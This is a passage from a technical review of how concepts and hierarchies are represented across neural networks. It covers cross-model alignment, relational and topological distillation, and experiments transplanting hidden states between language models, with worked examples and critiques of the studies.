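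They then compared the clusters with human categories such as suffixes, parts of speech and the entries of WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of which others. They counted a match when a cluster and a category overlapped by at least 90 per cent. The share of clusters with a match ranged from 43.6 per cent in XLNet to 72.4 per cent in XLM-R, although many of XLM-R's matching clusters held words that shared a string of letters.

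Sajjad and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters by judgement, because two standard methods for choosing the number gave no reliable answer. Their choice avoided both many tiny clusters and a few huge ones. Stopping the merging earlier might leave "husky" and "poodle" in separate clusters, and stopping later might put them together. Two networks can therefore appear to have different concepts merely because someone cut two similar trees of merges at different heights. Comparing the whole trees avoids this problem.

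### Husky, dog, animal

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry for such trees. They represent each concept by a vector and read the concept from a state by taking a dot product with that vector. Narrowing "animal" down to "dog" should not change how strongly the state reads as "animal", so the vector from animal to dog should be at right angles to the animal vector:

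$$(v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{animal}})\cdot v_{\text{animal}} = 0$$

In an invented example of this effect, animal is (4, 0, 0), dog is (4, 2, 0), cat is (4, −2, 0), husky is (4, 2, 1) and poodle is (4, 2, −1). All five vectors have a dot product of 16 with the animal vector. Their dot products with the dog vector are 20 for dog, husky and poodle, 16 for animal and 12 for cat, so a threshold between 16 and 20 separates the dogs from the rest.

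Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3 and found angles close to the predicted ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method covers only concepts that a model writes as a single token, so it cannot, for example, place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

A more serious objection comes from two posts, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which report that the same right angles occur almost everywhere, including where no hierarchy should produce them. This can happen because the child's words are also among the parent's. Suppose "tulip", "invoice", "Tuesday" and "gravel" have vectors of length 1, all at right angles. Call the average of all four the parent, (¼,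 ¼, ¼, ¼), and the average of the first two the child, (½, ½, 0, 0). The child minus the parent is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the parent even though the grouping is meaningless. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but they too build a parent's vector from words that include its children's.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) make a prediction that is less likely to hold by accident. Words close together in WordNet's tree tend to appear near each other in text more often than chance predicts, and this excess falls roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. Word2Vec learns its vectors from such co-occurrences. For a regular tree with two branches at every fork, Nava and Wyart prove that the main directions of variation split the tree from the top down. All the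 words have the same sign on the first direction, and the next separates the two largest branches, such as plants and animals. The directions that divide each branch, such as birds from fish, carry less variation.

Nava and Wyart tested this on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In both Word2Vec and Gemma's output vectors, the main directions matched the prediction much better than with the words shuffled. They conclude that a language model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies, since word statistics alone produce this geometry. If so, two models trained on similar text should share at least the broad divisions.

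### Why broad groups survive a rough translation

The same result explains how a translator can have a low average error and still lose fine distinctions. At the decay rate Nava and Wyart fitted, the direction separating plants from animals in a seven-word tree carries 1.5 times as much variation as the one separating bird from fish. The ratio between the top and bottom of a deep tree can be much larger.

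Suppose eight concepts have three coordinates each. The first coordinate is 4 for animals and −4 for vehicles. The second is 2 or −2 and separates dogs from cats, and cars from trucks. The third is 1 or −1 and separates huskies from poodles, with similar splits within cats, cars and trucks. Every concept's squared distance from the average is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. A translator that reproduces the first two coordinates and sets the third to zero leaves 1/21 of the variation unexplained, or less than 5 per cent, but gives huskies and poodles the same state.

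Fitting methods can push a translator in this direction. Suppose the receiver represents the eight concepts exactly as the sender does, and an experimenter fits a ridge map to the eight pairs with $\lambda = 8$. The map keeps 94 per cent of the first coordinate, 80 per cent of the second and half of the third. Whitening rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. This makes the third coordinate count as much as the first, but also magnifies any noise in it.

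*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) found a related imbalance when comparing vision networks with people who picked the odd one out of three images. Transforming one large network's representation space to better match human judgements raised its agreement with the majority from 50.2 to 68.0 per cent on broad distinctions, but only from 57.3 to 58.9 per cent on fine ones.

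A direct check for this kind of loss is to compare a translated concept only with its siblings. If the translated husky is no closer to the receiver's husky than to its poodle, the translator has lost the information about breed, even if its average error is low.

### Agreement across 44 networks

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how well concepts line up across 25 vision networks and 19 language models. They whitened each network's states, fitted one rotation per pair of networks on part of the data and tested it on the rest. Their main measure was the cosine between matching displacements, such as the vector from cat to dog in one network and the corresponding vector in the other.

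| Pair of networks | Between concepts | Between single inputs |
|---|---|---|
| two vision networks | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| vision and language | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement comes from learning. The agreement is higher for concepts than for single inputs, probably in part because averaging over a concept's members removes each member's peculiarities.

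Shang and colleagues also compared positions directly and got lower cosines for concepts (0.41, 0.36 and 0.25). They concluded that networks share the directions between things more than their locations. At least part of this difference comes from the measure, because their position comparison includes each network's average state, which cancels out of every displacement. If both sets of states have mean zero, the average dot product between matching displacements is twice that between matching states, and the average squared lengths also double. The translators described earlier subtract the averages before fitting, so the two measures should give nearly the same answer for them.

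The scores also average over many kinds of pair. Shang and colleagues leave a separate analysis of sibling concepts to future work, so the 0.91 does not show that the vector from husky to poodle points in the same direction in two language models.

### When the groups do not match

Suppose one network has a single cluster for canines, and another has separate clusters for dogs and wolves. Translating from the second network to the first loses a distinction but does little other harm, since both clusters can map into the canine region. Translating from the first to the second is worse, because the receiver may get a state that it never produces itself and that its later layers may handle badly. For example, if the receiver places dogs at (0, 2) and wolves at (0, −2), and the paired examples contain three dogs for every wolf, a least-squares map that doesn't separate them sends every canine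 to (0, 1).

The sender may encode the difference between dogs and wolves even if both fall in a single cluster, because they may differ consistently along a direction too weak to split it. Training a probe on labelled dogs and wolves would help to settle this before anyone attributes the error to the translator.

When two networks group concepts at different levels of detail, overlap should be measured in both directions. Suppose the sender's husky cluster holds 10 photographs, all of which are also in the receiver's dog cluster of 100. The dog cluster then contains all of the husky cluster, while the husky cluster contains only 10 per cent of the dog cluster. This asymmetry identifies the husky cluster as a subdivision of the dog cluster. Dividing the number of shared photographs by the number of distinct photographs in the two clusters gives 10 per cent, which looks like a poor match.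 One-to-one matching would also fail on the language models that Sajjad and colleagues studied. In the multilingual version of BERT, about a quarter of the clusters in each layer, some 250, matched a part of speech, although there were only a few dozen part-of-speech categories.

Some concepts have no counterpart at all, and a fitted map returns a point for them anyway. To look for what only one network represents, Shang and colleagues rotated several networks into common coordinates and computed

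$$S = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,M\,(M-1)}\sum_{a\neq b} Z_a^\top Z_b$$

where $Z_a$ holds network $a$'s states for $n$ inputs, $M$ is the number of networks, and the sum counts each pair of networks in both orders. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are directions in which the networks' states rise and fall together. Those with the smallest are the candidates for private content. For the same small number of dimensions, a linear probe classified ImageNet pictures better from the shared directions than from the private ones. But the two parts were far from independent once Shang and colleagues used a measure that detects curved relations. Some content that looks private to a rotation may therefore be a bent version of something shared.

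To supply visual detail missing from CLIP, ShadowCLIP combines it with DINO, a vision network that captures more of this detail. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains small modules, one of which combines the two networks' image states. On MMVP, a test of such detail, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 26.0 per cent for the smaller version of CLIP. The combined system must still run DINO on every new image, and CLIP on its own still lacks the added distinctions.

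### Copying similarities instead of coordinates

Experimenters who can retrain the receiver have another option, called relational distillation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities among inputs and is free to choose its own coordinates. Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, give one of the simplest versions. Let $Q_T$ hold the teacher's states for a batch of $b$ inputs, one per row, and $Q_S$ the student's. The product $Q_T Q_T^\top$ is a $b \times b$ table of dot products between inputs. Dividing each row by its length gives $G_T$, and the same steps give $G_S$ for the student. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two tables:

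$$L_{\text{SP}} = \frac{1}{b^2}\,\lVert G_T - G_S\rVert_F^2$$

As with CKA, rotating the teacher's space doesn't change the result. The tables have the same size even if the networks' layers have different widths, so the method needs no translator. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists other versions that compare whole classes or image regions instead of single inputs.

On CIFAR-10, Tung and Mori used a teacher with 0.7 million weights to train a student with 0.2 million. The student's error was 8.74 per cent without a teacher, 7.94 per cent with ordinary distillation on the teacher's class probabilities, and 7.52 per cent with the similarity loss. The teacher's error was 6.07 per cent. In four of five teacher-student pairings, the similarity loss gave the lowest error of the three distillation methods they compared.

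This loss also favours broad distinctions. Suppose a teacher places a husky at (3, 1), a poodle at (3, −1) and a car at (−3, 0). A student with only one coordinate puts both dogs at 3 and the car at −3. Its loss is only 0.002, although it has merged the two breeds. A student that gives all three inputs the same state has a loss of 0.59, about 300 times as large. Training therefore pushes the student strongly to separate dogs from cars, but very weakly to separate the breeds.

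Shang and colleagues compared feature distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's states directly, with a relational loss, which does not. The teacher was CLIP, and the student was a vision network of the same size that had already learned to classify images. After ten passes through the data, the cosine between corresponding displacements in deep layers had risen from 0.48 to 0.62 with feature distillation and to 0.74 with the relational loss, so the relational loss copied the teacher's arrangement more closely.

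### Topological Concept Representations

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compare networks by a summary of their concepts instead of by similarities among inputs. Their method, Topological Concept Representations (TCR), starts from a list of concepts and gives each one a score for how well a probe can read it. Let $L_i^0$ be the error of the best constant guess for concept $i$, and $L_i^\star$ the error of the best probe. The score is

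$$m_i = L_i^0 - L_i^\star$$

which they can divide by $L_i^0$ to put all concepts on one scale. If the constant guess has an error of 0.25 and the probe an error of 0.05, the normalised score is 0.8.

The next step measures how far two concepts depend on the same information. A method called LEACE edits the states so that no linear probe can read concept $i$ any longer. A new probe then tries to read concept $j$ from the edited states. The interference of $i$ with $j$ is the fraction of $j$'s score that disappears:

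$$r_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{m_j(\text{after erasing } i)}{m_j(\text{before})}$$

If erasing "husky" lowers the score for "dog" from 0.7 to 0.07, the interference is 0.9. Averaging the two directions gives a single interaction $\rho_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The merge level of the two concepts is then

$$s_{ij} = \min(m_i, m_j)\,\rho_{ij}$$

so two concepts can never merge at a level above the weaker one's score.

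Suppose a teacher has scores of 0.8 for husky, 0.7 for dog and 0.6 for car.

| Pair | Interaction | Weaker score | Merge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky and dog | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| dog and car | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| husky and car | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The method builds the hierarchy by lowering a threshold from the top. Husky appears at 0.8 and dog at 0.7, and the two join at 0.63. Car appears at 0.6 and joins the pair at 0.06 through its link with dog. The link between husky and car at 0.03 changes nothing because they are already in the same group. With $n$ concepts, only $n - 1$ links affect the hierarchy.

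When two groups join, the one with the lower peak ends, and the method records its merge level and its peak score. Dog becomes the point (0.63, 0.7) and car becomes (0.06, 0.6). Husky never ends, so the method assigns it a level below all the others, here 0, and it becomes (0, 0.8). TCR compares these sets of points, called persistence diagrams, between networks.

The tree joins dog to husky because husky has the higher score. It is not a taxonomy, since the calculation does not record that a husky is a kind of dog.

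### Matching two hierarchies

To compare two diagrams, the method pairs their points and adds up the differences. Matching $(s, m)$ with $(s', m')$ costs

$$|s - s'|^q + |m - m'|^q$$

where $q$ is usually 1 or 2. A point can also stay unmatched, at the cost of moving it to $\left(\tfrac{s+m}{2}, \tfrac{s+m}{2}\right)$, where the merge level equals the score and the concept no longer stands out from its group. The total for the cheapest pairing, before taking a root, is the loss that training reduces.

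Suppose a student has scores of 0.7 for husky, 0.5 for dog and 0.6 for car, with interactions of 0.8 between husky and dog, 0.2 between dog and car, and 0.05 between husky and car. With $q = 2$ and each concept matched to itself, the costs are:

| Concept | Teacher | Student | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.7) | 0.010 |
| dog | (0.63, 0.7) | (0.40, 0.5) | 0.093 |
| car | (0.06, 0.6) | (0.10, 0.6) | 0.002 |

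But the penalty for leaving both dog points unmatched would be only 0.007, because dog barely stands out from husky in either network. A free matching would therefore discard the comparison that matters most here. Pont and Garth can prevent this by fixing the pairs when they know which concept is which.

Even with fixed pairs, a point records when a concept merged but not what it merged with. Suppose the teacher also has a truck concept with a score of 0.5, which joins car at 0.45. A student could have the same scores but join truck to the dogs at 0.45, while car still joins everything at 0.06. Both networks give truck the point (0.45, 0.5), and all the other points agree too, so the matching cost is zero even though the student has grouped trucks with dogs. Pont and Garth acknowledge that the summary discards information and mention a richer structure, the merge tree, that records which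 groups join.

TCR has an advantage over similarity-preserving distillation because its normalised scores depend on how well a probe can read a concept, regardless of how much of the overall variation the concept accounts for. A dog's breed can therefore count as much as the difference between animals and vehicles. Pont and Garth also proved that, with least-squares probes, any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the diagram unchanged, including uneven stretches that would alter a table of similarities.

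### Transferring concepts on CIFAR-100

Pont and Garth tested the method on CIFAR-100 using image classifiers. The teacher had 7.4 million weights, and the two students, ResNet8x4 and ShuffleNetV2, had 1.2 million and 1.4 million. They extracted the concepts from the teacher, using dictionary learning to express its last hidden states as sparse combinations of 20 components. Each component was a concept, and the amount of it in a picture was the concept's value. They learned the components from nine small, overlapping crops of each picture.

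Measuring interference for every pair of 20 concepts during training would be slow, so the transfer runs instead set $\rho_{ij}$ to the squared cosine between the directions that best predict the two concepts in whitened states. Squaring removes the sign, so two exactly opposite concepts count as fully interacting. The student's diagram came from its 2,048 most recent training states, and training moved it towards the teacher's fixed diagram.

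To measure concept recoverability, Pont and Garth fitted a linear probe that predicts the teacher's concept values from the student's states. They report the percentage of variation in those values that the probe explains on new pictures, averaged over the 20 concepts.

| Training | ResNet8x4: recoverability | ResNet8x4: accuracy | ShuffleNetV2: recoverability | ShuffleNetV2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
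| no teacher | 41.50 | 72.35 | 52.65 | 72.58 |
| ordinary distillation | 54.07 | 73.35 | 66.64 | 74.62 |
| FitNet | 41.05 | 73.19 | 53.52 | 74.25 |
| similarity-preserving | 54.51 | 73.00 | 67.62 | 76.04 |
| TCR, 10 concepts | 57.18 | 73.68 | 66.83 | 74.97 |
| TCR, 20 concepts | 60.05 | 73.55 | 66.67 | 75.02 |

FitNet, which trains a middle layer of the student to predict the teacher's states, did not make the concepts easier to read from ResNet8x4's last hidden layer. TCR achieved much higher recoverability than every other method for this student. For ShuffleNetV2, TCR scored slightly higher than ordinary distillation, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. Similarity-preserving distillation scored best on both measures for ShuffleNetV2.

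The comparison favours TCR because its loss included ordinary distillation, while FitNet and similarity-preserving distillation ran without it. Ordinary distillation alone reached 54.07, so the fairest measure of what the diagram added for ResNet8x4 is the rise from 54.07 to 60.05. Combining the similarity loss with ordinary distillation might have narrowed the gap further.

Training with 20 concepts also optimised nearly the quantity the test measured, on the same concepts. The 10-concept run is a better test of transfer because its concepts came from a separately fitted dictionary. It scored 57.18 on the 20 test concepts, about 3 points above ordinary distillation. The table does not show how much of either gain came from matching the merge levels, since raising the concept scores alone might have had a similar effect.

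Pont and Garth then varied the number of concepts and the size of the crops, comparing ResNet8x4's recoverability with that of similarity-preserving distillation. Concepts from whole pictures gave an advantage on the bank of concepts used in training, but not on banks of other sizes. Concepts from crops also gave an advantage on banks not used in training, averaging 0.48 points with four crops per picture, 1.16 with nine and 1.39 with sixteen. This may be because small parts such as textures recur across dictionaries more than whole scenes do. Pont and Garth also raise the possibility that local concepts were harder to read after similarity-preserving distillation, which left more room for improvement.

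### What a readable concept leaves unproved

The untaught ResNet8x4 already had a recoverability of 41.50, so TCR mostly made existing information easier to read. An average over 20 concepts can't show whether the student gained any concept it had lacked.

A readable concept may also have no effect on the student's predictions. ResNet8x4's last hidden state has 256 dimensions, and a linear layer maps it to scores for 100 classes, so at least 156 independent directions in that state have no effect on any score. Training could place a concept entirely along those directions, where a probe could recover it perfectly even though it didn't affect the classifier's output. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points over ordinary distillation while recoverability rose by 6, so the accuracy gain does little to rule this out.

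A successful probe also doesn't show that the student represents the same thing as the teacher. If most huskies in the pictures stand on snow, a probe can predict "husky" from a student that detects only snow. Class membership may play a similar role on CIFAR-100. Ordinary distillation gives the student only the teacher's class probabilities, yet it raised ResNet8x4's recoverability by more than 12 points.

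Pont and Garth's experiments on erasing concepts show that failed probes are ambiguous too. One experiment used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, and tried to remove information about the background from a network's states while keeping information about the bird. With LEACE alone, accuracy was 13.7 per cent on the combination of bird and background where the network did worst. Training a small network to lower the merge level of the two concepts before applying LEACE raised this to 74.5 per cent. The average gain across seven erasure methods and four datasets was 21.9 points, so changing the merge levels affected behaviour.

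Linear probes scored below 10 when reading the background from these edited Waterbirds states, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A small nonlinear network still scored 78.6, compared with 79.8 before any editing. Most of the information about the background therefore remained, in a form that a receiver's later layers might still be able to use.

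## Running a frozen network on another network's internal states

A probe can detect information that a network never uses. To test whether a network can use a translated state, researchers therefore insert the state into the network and see how the output changes. The receiving network is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, so its later layers must process the inserted state as they would one of the network's own.

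### From Berlin to Paris

Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a language model answers "Berlin". In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed this model's answer to "Paris" using a single hidden state from another language model, the sender. They recorded the sender's state at the word "France" at one layer, translated it, and put it in place of the first model's (the receiver's) state at "Germany". The receiver's remaining layers then finished the computation.

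The state is swapped at the last token of the subject because of how language models seem to recall facts. The early and middle layers build up a state at that token, and later layers use it to look up the answer in the network's weights. Swapping the state before the lookup changes the subject of the question, but the receiving network must still retrieve the answer from its own weights.

The translator is the Procrustes map with a different scale. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ again standing for the centred sender and receiver states,

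$$T(x) = \bar y + sR(x-\bar x), \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}} .$$

This $s$ gives the translated states the same overall spread as the receiver's own states. The least-squares scale is smaller whenever the fit is imperfect, because moving uncertain predictions towards the average reduces their squared error. In the earlier example with four pairs, least squares gives 1.71 and this rule gives 2. Too small a scale would move the translated state for "France" closer to that of an average subject.

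Cheng and colleagues tested 20 sender–receiver pairs drawn from 12 language models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they kept only the facts that both models could recall unaided and fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of these. They chose the two layers using a second set of facts and measured success on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set.

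The receiver gave the sender's answer in 41 per cent of swaps in the median pair, and in 34 to 46 per cent across all pairs. The best control for each pair, such as a random rotation or one fitted to shuffled facts, scored between 0.6 and 2.2 per cent.

Even the receiver's own state for "France" worked only 55 per cent of the time in the median pair. One likely reason is that the states for later words in the prompt already contained information about Germany from the layers below the swap. The 41 per cent is therefore better judged against 55 than against 100. Within individual pairs, the translated state was 60 to 93 per cent as effective as the receiver's own.

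More flexible maps seldom improved on the rotation. The table counts the pairs in which each alternative did significantly better or worse.

| Map | Better than the rotation | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| rotation of whitened states | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| small trained network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
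| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Rescaling removed most of ridge regression's disadvantage, which suggests that the main problem was that it shrank the states. In its usual form, Wasserstein Procrustes has to find both which states match and how to rotate them.

Rotations also worked in sequence. Translating from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of translating directly from A to C. This is better evidence of a common arrangement than separate maps between pairs, and vec2vec lacked this kind of check for its text encoders. Keeping only 256 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) in each model preserved a median of 74 per cent of the accuracy.

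### Whose knowledge produced the answer

The receiver in the main test had already learned that Paris is the capital of France. Swapping in the translated state made it answer a question about France when its prompt named Germany, but did not give the receiver a fact or concept it lacked.

Another experiment used what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts that a model stores but fails to recall. A translated state from another model recovered 18 per cent of them. Control methods recovered at most 1.1 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the model represents the subject poorly, even though its weights contain the answer.

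Alternatively, the sender's state at "France" may already contain "Paris" in a form that the receiver can output without looking anything up. Testing facts on which the two models disagree would help distinguish these explanations. For example, if the models attribute different books to the same author, a receiver doing its own lookup should give its own answer rather than the sender's.

### Trask's claim of validation

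Two days after Cheng and colleagues published their results, Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that networks are converging on the same neurons and that AI companies are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI. Trask expects training to become much cheaper, then capability to plateau once networks have no new concepts left to learn, which would make self-improving AI less dangerous. The title is unconditional, but Trask introduces several of these predictions with "if true".

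The swap is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that a state translated between models from different developers can partly replace the receiver's own, while a randomly rotated state almost never can. It also supports the idea that these models arrange at least some subjects in a similar way.

Success with a rotation does not show that the models have the same neurons, since networks with identical neurons would need only a reordering. Even in McCann's copies of one small model, individual features correlated only weakly after rotation.

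Trask also supposes that 99.99 per cent of what a new network learns may already exist in earlier ones. The experiment cannot support any such figure, because Cheng and colleagues excluded facts that only one model knew. A test on shared facts also cannot show how many concepts future networks have yet to learn.

The Platonic hypothesis covers networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, but all 12 models in the experiment are language models. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem implies that agreement between text and images depends on how the training examples are paired, so agreement among language models does not establish whether networks trained on different kinds of data would agree.

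The hypothesis also predicts that more capable networks match better. Seven of the 20 pairs have the same receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, and their results show no such trend:

| Sender | Parameters | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1 | 2B | 38% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 7B | 44% |
| GLM-4 | 9B | 46% |
| Gemma-2 | 9B | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 40% |
| Gemma-2 | 27B | 35% |

Seven senders are too few to refute the prediction, especially since each pair had its own set of facts, but the results don't support it either.

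### Well-aligned states that broke the receiver

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) found that a translator can fit well and still ruin the receiver's answers. The sender was Pythia-160M and the receiver Pythia-410M, two small language models that split text into the same tokens. The receiver had to answer questions that required combining several statements from a passage.

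Their linear map produced states with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the receiver's own, and it explained 88 per cent of the variation after they scaled all states to length 1. They then inserted translated states across the whole prompt, two-thirds of the way through the receiver's layers. The table gives the share of 396 questions for which the output contained the right answer.

| States after the chosen layer | Correct |
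|---|---|
| receiver's own, untouched | 8.8% |
| receiver's own, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| receiver's own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| partial blend of the two | 4.9% |
| translated, rescaled to the receiver's usual length | 0.8% |
| translated, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| random, at the receiver's usual length | 0.0% |

The small gain from adding a translated vector could be due to chance. The lack of a clear gain is unsurprising, because both models had read the same passage and the sender was the smaller model. A perfect translation would have reproduced the receiver's own states, which score 8.8 per cent. A text message from the sender did no better, scoring 8.3 per cent.

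The collapse under replacement is more informative. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. As with Maiorca's sentence translations, a cosine of 0.97 means little if the states all point in mostly the same direction, because the remaining error can be larger than the differences that carry the meaning. The 88 per cent may also overstate the quality of the translation, since a few very large coordinates can account for most of the variation in a language model's states.

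Zhang and Xin also inserted translated states from other questions. The receiver answered 0.5 per cent of questions correctly with these and 0.8 per cent with the right states, a difference within the variation between runs. The receiver therefore showed no sign of using question-specific information.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) used a small trained network to translate middle-layer states between three pairs of language models, with mixed results. On 20 new questions, the translated state was closest to the receiver's state for the same question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

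Cárdenas Piepereit then gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced the state at its last token with the translated state for a question. A trial succeeded if the text that followed was closer, in the receiver's own space, to that question than to the other 19. With Qwen2-0.5B as the sender and Phi-3-mini as the receiver, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. Neither pair with Mistral-7B as the receiver showed an effect, although the translator had matched states just as well for those pairs.

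The positive result was barely statistically significant, and the 30 trials were ten questions repeated three times each. Most of the generated texts did not answer the question, and the states seem to have conveyed only its general subject. For example, a state for "What is the square of 9?" led to a calculation of a triangle's area, and one for a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

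### Correcting a receiver's mistakes

A larger experiment tried to improve the receiver's answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, paired five larger language models with four smaller ones and selected the questions that the larger model answered correctly and the smaller one got wrong. They fitted a ridge map to the two models' states at the last token of each question. While the smaller model generated its answer, they blended the translated state $\hat h$ into its own state $h$:

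$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\hat h$$

after rescaling $\hat h$ to the length of $h$. They tried four layers in each model and eight values of $\alpha$, which makes 128 settings per pair.

With the best setting for each pair, the method corrected 14 to 50 per cent of the mistakes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it corrected 8.5 to 43.3 per cent. The average was about 25 per cent on each.

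These figures probably overstate transfer. Choosing the best of 128 settings after seeing the results favours lucky ones. Any disturbance would also correct some wrong answers, and the study's three controls, which all test how well the map fits, don't show how many a random vector of the same length would have corrected. Because the test used only questions that the receiver had got wrong, it couldn't count right answers that the method would have made wrong.

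The results do agree with those of Zhang and Xin on replacement. The receivers benefited, if at all, from modest changes that left their own states largely intact. On GSM8K the best $\alpha$ was almost always 0.25, the smallest value tried, and values of 0.8 or above corrected no mistakes. On TruthfulQA the median best value was 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a map fitted and how many mistakes it corrected (a correlation of −0.07). They also report that a rotation fitted worse than a map trained on shuffled states, which seems to contradict the success of rotations in the France experiment. But their rotation had no shift or scale, and their measure, the share of variation explained, penalises a rotation heavily. Let $c$ be the overall correlation between the two sets of centred states after the best rotation. The share explained is

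$$c^2 \ \text{ with the least-squares scale}, \qquad 2c-1 \ \text{ with the matched spread}.$$

If $c$ is 0.4, the first is 0.16 and the second is −0.2, which is worse than always guessing the average. For any given state, the outputs of the two maps point in exactly the same direction. In the France experiment, the scale with the worse fit by this measure gave better swaps.

The maps also failed badly outside the subject they were fitted on. A map fitted to TruthfulQA had an average score of −3.8 on GSM8K, and one fitted to GSM8K scored −1.7 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate parts of the space. But the maps in this test were fitted on only 200 questions, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the states, so they may have been unreliable in directions those questions did not cover.

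### What differs between the experiments

The four experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Task | Layers | States changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | recalling a fact both models know | best on separate validation facts | one, at the subject | replacement |
| Pythia models | combining statements from a passage | fixed in advance | the whole prompt | addition, blending or replacement |
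| Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral | continuing from "Answer:" | middle layer | one, at the end of the prompt | replacement |
| Correcting mistakes | answering a question the receiver got wrong | best of 16 combinations | states during generation | mostly blending |

The task probably matters most. A state that identifies a subject, such as France, can tolerate a fair amount of error because the receiving network only has to distinguish it from other countries. The states across a whole passage must preserve who did what to whom, so roughly correct states may not be enough.

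The number of replaced states also matters. In the France experiment, all the other words in the prompt kept their own states, so the request for a capital city was still intact. Replacing the states for the whole prompt puts an error into every state that the later layers can use.

Which token receives the state can also determine whether the method works. Cárdenas Piepereit first tried the first token of the prompt, where the state in these models is unusually large and hardly depends on the text. Replacing that state wrecked the rest of the generated text. The map in that study was also fitted to one state per question, apparently an average over the question's tokens, which the receiver would not normally have at the last token. Cheng and colleagues both fitted and tested their map on states at the last token of a subject.

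It also matters whether the receiver already has the information. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave a receiver a passage with the answer blanked out and gave the sender the complete passage. When both were copies of the same model, putting the sender's hidden states into the receiver passed on the answer without any training, though they had to specify where the missing words were and choose a suitable layer. When the sender came from a different family, none of their methods made the receiver more accurate than it was with no help.

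No experiment has varied these factors one at a time with the same models. Repeating the France swap on the two Pythia models would show whether the models or the task caused the failure there.

Zhang and Xin recommend training translators for their effect on the receiver instead of for their fit. *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) describes such a method. It multiplies a fixed vector $v$ from the sender by a matrix $P$, adds the result to the receiver's states at every position, and adjusts $P$ until the frozen receiver gives better answers. But an unrestricted matrix can turn any non-zero $v$ into any other vector, so training $P$ is much like training a new vector directly for the receiver. Good answers therefore do not show that the sender contributed anything. Repeating the training with a random $v$ would test whether it did.

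### Sharing attention memory

Another group of methods passes a model's attention memory instead of its hidden states. At each layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. When the model processes a new token, it computes a query $q$, compares it with all the earlier keys, and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$\sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_t/\sqrt d}}{\sum_u e^{\,q\cdot k_u/\sqrt d}}$$

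where $d$ is the length of a key. The model stores the keys and values so that it need not recompute them for each new token. This store is called the KV cache, and a second model could in principle continue from it without reading the prompt.

Small errors in the keys can have large effects because the tokens share a fixed total weight. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 2 in the exponent, they receive 73 and 27 per cent of the weight. Errors that lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 1 reverse these shares.

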